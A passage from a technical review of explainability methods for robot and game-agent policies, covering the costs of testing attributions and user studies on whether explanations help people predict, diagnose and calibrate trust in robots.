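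Planting a cue comes closest to a test that works for all four methods. For the brake-light car, a developer could check whether the attribution ranks the light first, whether blocking attention to the light changes the braking, whether the tree has a rule about the light, and whether the counterfactual switches it off. The result also depends on the set-up, because the tree and the counterfactual search can find the light only if the developer includes it among their inputs. A method that finds a conspicuous light may still miss a subtler shortcut.

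### What the tests cost

The table gives rough times for π0.5, based on 0.079 seconds per run of the policy and 5.18 seconds per ISS map. The estimates are for a 7 × 7 grid over the image, 40,000 training frames and physical trials of 30 seconds.

| Test | What it requires | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion and insertion on one frame | 98 runs of the policy | 8 seconds |
| Stability with ten noisy copies | 11 maps | 1 minute |
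| Mask overlap | Outlines of the objects | No extra runs of the policy |
| ROAR at five removal levels, three times each | A map for every frame and 15 new policies | 58 hours for one set of maps, plus training |
| Planted cue | New demonstrations and two trained policies | Mostly recording and training time |
| Deletion and insertion in rollouts, 16 trials for each of five block counts | 160 trials per task | 80 minutes, plus resetting the scene |

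Producing a ranking from rollouts can take far more trials than testing it. *IMPACT-VLA* uses 128 random orders of the blocks, and each order requires one more trial than there are blocks. With 20 blocks, the total is 2,688 trials, or more than 22 hours of continuous movement for a single task on a physical arm. Removing one block at a time would take 21 trials per repetition.

A ranking sometimes needs fewer trials than an exact estimate. Agia found that CUPID's ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 trials on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one. For each physical task, Agia used only 25. CUPID only had to separate helpful demonstrations from harmful ones, which requires less precision than measuring how much each one helped.

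## Do explanations help people predict and correct a robot?

A faithful explanation is useful only if it helps somebody do something, such as predict the robot's next action or work out why it failed. Researchers test this by giving people such tasks with and without explanations. So far, explanations have helped with some tasks and not others, and most of the tests used games or simulations instead of working robots.

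### What user studies measure

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Say what the robot will do next | Some actions are obvious without an explanation |
| Description | Explain the robot's strategy or goals | Researchers have to decide what counts as correct |
| Diagnosis | Find the cause of a failure | Researchers must already know the cause |
| Choice of agent | Pick the better of two policies | The result depends on how different the policies are |
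| Reliance | Decide when to let the robot continue | The robot has to be wrong some of the time |
| Ratings | Score satisfaction, trust or workload | People report their impressions, which may be wrong |

An operator's reliance on a robot, meaning which actions they let it take, shows whether their trust matches its reliability. Suppose a robot would choose the correct action in 80 of 100 situations, and an operator can stop it before each one. Without explanations, the operator allows 64 of the 80 correct actions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the operator trusts the robot more and allows 76 correct actions and 18 wrong ones. The number of good decisions rises from 74 to 78, but the operator now stops only 2 errors instead of 10. A trust questionnaire would measure the rise in trust but not the missed errors.

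People's ratings of their own trust and understanding often don't match their behaviour. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies, mostly of systems other than robots. Explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. In one study, people said they trusted a model but didn't follow its suggestions. In another, participants rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it.

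### Predicting and describing an agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people with no AI training on a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, an agent attacked one of four objects. Participants predicted the target, then saw the agent's choice along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Reward bars split the agent's predicted reward for each action into types, such as points for damaging an enemy and penalties for damaging a friend.

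Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars had a significant effect overall (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. All eight participants who noticed this had seen reward bars. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps, but that could easily be chance.

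Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. For four decisions, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. For three others, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. No group improved over the session.

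Two explanations also took more effort than one. The group that saw both maps and bars was slowed at every decision by more than the separate delays from maps and bars added together. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Choosing which moments to show

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined saliency maps with short videos of an agent playing Pac-Man. Some videos showed moments drawn at random from recorded games, and others showed important moments, where the agent's best action had a much higher expected reward than its second-best. This criterion resembles the weighting VIPER uses to train decision trees. Near-duplicates were left out so that the videos covered different situations.

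The 133 participants watched three agents trained with different rewards. They named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy and chose the better agent from each pair.

| Video | Better agent chosen | Score for naming important objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
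| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Showing important moments significantly improved both results when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve either. When people saw ordinary moments, the maps may have made them worse at naming the important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps helped in that case (p = 0.965). A test for harm would have given p of about 0.035, but one such result among many tests is weak evidence.

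Most participants never mentioned the maps when justifying their answers. The maps may have been hard to follow because they changed as the video played. They seemed to help people notice that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, but it was uncertain whether they improved people's descriptions of the agents' strategies overall (p = 0.088). An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people could match saliency maps to Pac-Man scenes, but according to Huber and colleagues, the maps gave no clear advantage in predicting the next move.

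A robot developer could use the same approach to choose which parts of a long recording to review, provided the policy has reward estimates.

### Showing what would have happened

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people what a simulated car would have done after a different decision. Their method, COViz, makes the car take its second-best action once, then returns control to its policy for several steps. A video shows the result alongside what the car did originally. Participants had to work out which behaviour each car's policy favoured more, such as driving fast or changing lanes.

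The first experiment analysed answers from 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the car only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Counterfactual outcomes | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Counterfactual outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination clearly improved understanding, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the ordinary video had the fewest correct answers and the highest average satisfaction. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three types of explanation. They again did best with the combination, at 63%, but 53% ranked it last. That experiment always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the first experiment's result.

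The results for each explanation alone are less convincing. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but guessing between two answers is correct half the time, so the description holds only if participants had a third option, such as "no preference".

The method would also need adapting for most robots, because changing a single command has almost no visible effect. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead.

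Counterfactuals have had mixed success in helping people diagnose failures. *ACTER* (2024) tested 60 people on finding and correcting an agent's failures. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Non-experts who received the full counterfactuals were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures. Singh and colleagues' generated images did help people find the cause of a failure, but participants in *ACTER* had to reason through a longer chain of actions.

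*RACCER* (2023) showed 153 people either its own counterfactuals or those of GANterfactual-RL. Participants who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agents' actions with 76.19% accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether either method is better than no explanation, because people given none might also have predicted many of the actions correctly.

### The same estimate in different words

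Explanations that people rate as useful may differ from others only in wording. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) analysed ratings from 183 people in an online survey. Participants saw a robot act in four scenarios: a grid world, a simulated building, a simulated sorting task and a video of a physical Nao robot. After each action, they read an explanation based on either the action's Q-value (the expected total reward) or its probability of success, and rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

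| Group | Explanation | Q-value | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low expertise | Chosen action only | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Low expertise | Comparison with another action | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| High expertise | Chosen action only | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| High expertise | Comparison with another action | 7.26 | 8.15 |

The 84 people who reported little or no expertise in machine learning strongly preferred probabilities, while the 22 who rated themselves as experts found both useful. Non-experts gave slightly higher ratings to the "counterfactual" explanations, which compared the chosen action with another one. But each action always came with only one type of explanation, so people may have been responding to the situation rather than the comparison.

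One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used calculates the probability directly from the Q-value:

probability = ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1

where R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. With R = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%, the figure that participants saw for one of the Nao's actions. This isn't a measured success rate. Q-values can fall simply because the goal is more steps away, so a longer but equally safe route could get a lower "probability".

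The ratings therefore show that non-experts prefer an estimate expressed as a chance of success. They don't show whether the estimate is correct or helps people predict what the robot will do. People could give the same rating to an explanation that stated an 89.7% chance of success even if the robot succeeded only half the time.

### Highlighting objects around a moving robot

De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, tested a way to show attribution scores on the objects around a robot. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a simulated robot drive towards a goal through a scene with five obstacles. The robot's policy received the goal's position and 15 readings from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance in all directions. The policy then set the robot's forward and turning speeds.

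The researchers calculated the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each distance reading. They took the absolute values and rescaled them into scores, so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Each object got the highest score of any lidar ray that hit it, and the display outlined the object in white, with a thicker line for a higher score.

Every participant saw all four combinations of outlines (on or off) and lidar rays (visible or hidden), with 12 scenes for each. The order of the combinations differed between participants. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and participants then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot.

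The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the attribution scores using Kendall's τ:

τ = (A − D) / N

Here A is the number of pairs of objects in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and N the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1. The outlines raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.52. Five objects make ten pairs, so without ties this is an increase from about 7.1 pairs in the right order to about 7.6.

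The improvement was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that people understood the policy better. The outlines displayed the same scores that defined the correct ranking, so participants only had to compare the outlines' thickness. Without outlines, people did almost as well, perhaps by picking objects that were close to the robot or in its path.

The scores are also an incomplete measure of importance. An object that made the robot turn without changing its speed would get a low score. Ignoring the signs gives the same outline to an object whose approach slows the robot and one whose approach speeds it up. Because of the rescaling, one object can have a thick outline even when no object has much effect.

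Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour. The average was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with either one alone and 5.6 with both. The lidar rays improved these ratings as much as the outlines did but had no significant effect on the rankings. Neither display significantly changed trust. Participants didn't have to predict the robot's next movement, so the evidence that the displays made the robot more predictable comes from their impressions.

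### How much should an assistive robot say?

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken explanations on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot led 12 people along a hallway by a harness handle. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model described the robot's movements in up to eight words at a time, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Each person completed six walks and answered a questionnaire after each.

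| Information given to the language model | Time between explanations | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacles in one camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles in one frame and the planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles in four frames and the planned path | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People were most satisfied with the middle version. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage was significant only over the most detailed version. That version used more frames and spoke more often, so it's unclear from the experiment which change people disliked. Trust averaged 3.81 for the middle version and 3.49 for the most detailed, but this difference was not significant after correction.

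The sighted participants found the frequent comments excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. These two also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, though some sighted participants wanted the exact figures. Two people are too few to determine how much detail to give, but these differences are a reason to study more blind users.

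Satisfaction and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.949). Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations could increase trust. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, and someone who enjoyed a smooth walk might have scored both highly regardless of what the robot said.

### Why a wrong explanation can raise trust

People who can't inspect a policy often judge its explanation by how plausible or confident it sounds. In the guide-robot study, both of the participants who were blind or visually impaired said the robot's definite statements made them feel safe or comfortable, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". Yet the system sometimes announced turns that weren't there. Its language model had to infer the reason for a turn, because it received a list of obstacles and the planned path but not which obstacle had caused the path to bend.

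People can also overrate a robot because they misread a correct explanation. In pilot studies for the Pac-Man experiment, one agent had not yet learned which information mattered, and its saliency was spread across the screen. Some people thought this agent was good because they took the spread to mean it was considering more information.

Trust can rise even when an agent performs badly, as it did in Singh and colleagues' coffee-making experiment. In one of the non-robot studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, people given explanations were worse at spotting a model's incorrect predictions.

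None of the robot and game studies described here deliberately gave people an unfaithful explanation and measured whether they relied on it. Researchers could test this with the brake-light car by showing some participants a faithful map that highlights the light and others a false map that highlights a pedestrian. They could then count how often each group stops the car before it makes a mistake.

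### Which results have other researchers repeated?

Few studies compare the same explanations on the same task. Some broader patterns have appeared more than once:

| Comparison | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency maps or no maps | Strategy game and two Pac-Man studies | No consistent improvement |
| Important or ordinary moments | Two sets of Pac-Man experiments | Important moments helped people choose the better agent |
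| Counterfactual outcomes with reward bars, or either alone | Two experiments by Amitai and colleagues | Understanding improved with both |
| Counterfactuals or less informative explanations of failure | *ACTER* and Singh and colleagues | Opposite results on different tasks |
| Probabilities or Q-values | One survey by Cruz and colleagues | Non-experts strongly preferred probabilities |
| Object outlines or no outlines | One experiment by de Heuvel and colleagues | Slightly better rankings |
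| Different amounts of spoken detail | One experiment by Young and colleagues | The middle version had the highest ratings |

Earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, with 88 participants, also support showing people important moments. Ofra Amir worked on both sets of Pac-Man experiments, so the second is not a fully independent replication. Both experiments that combined counterfactual outcomes with reward bars came from the same research group and used the same simulated road.

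About half of the relevant studies in Rong and colleagues' review found that explanations increased trust, while the other half did not. In one driving study, explanations raised trust when the driving was simulated but not when the study used real-world footage.

Only Young and colleagues' participants interacted with a physical robot. Cruz and colleagues' participants watched a video of the Nao, and those in the object-outline study saw a virtual robot. The other experiments used games or simulations. None of these studies tested whether people could understand a VLA's attention weights.

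### Who needs the explanation?

Developers can spend hours on a single decision and rerun the policy to test a suspected fault. Reward bars helped some non-experts find a fault in the strategy-game agent, so the bars might also help developers whose policies have separate reward estimates. In Huber and colleagues' study, people with AI training seemed to benefit more from saliency maps, but only 17 of them completed the agent-comparison task, four or five per group. None of these experiments tested professional engineers repairing a robot.

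An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to intervene. Anderson and colleagues gave participants up to eight minutes for most decisions, and some of those who saw both explanations still ran out of time. They suggest letting people request explanations when they need more detail. The most useful measure for an operator would be how often an explanation leads them to stop a robot that is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. None of the studies measured this with a working robot.

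A bystander mainly needs to know whether the robot has detected them and where it will go next. The virtual-reality participants watched from beside the robot, as a bystander would, but they had received instructions and practised first. Someone passing a robot in a corridor would have to understand its display immediately. Unlike bystanders, the people led by the guide robot depended on it to move safely.

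An accident investigator needs to find the cause of one event, so satisfaction and general trust matter much less. The failure studies come closest to this task, but their participants were non-experts diagnosing simulated agents, and the researchers already knew the answers. A more realistic test would give investigators recordings from a physical robot after engineers had planted a fault in it. The researchers could then check whether an explanation helped the investigators find that fault or led them to blame something else.
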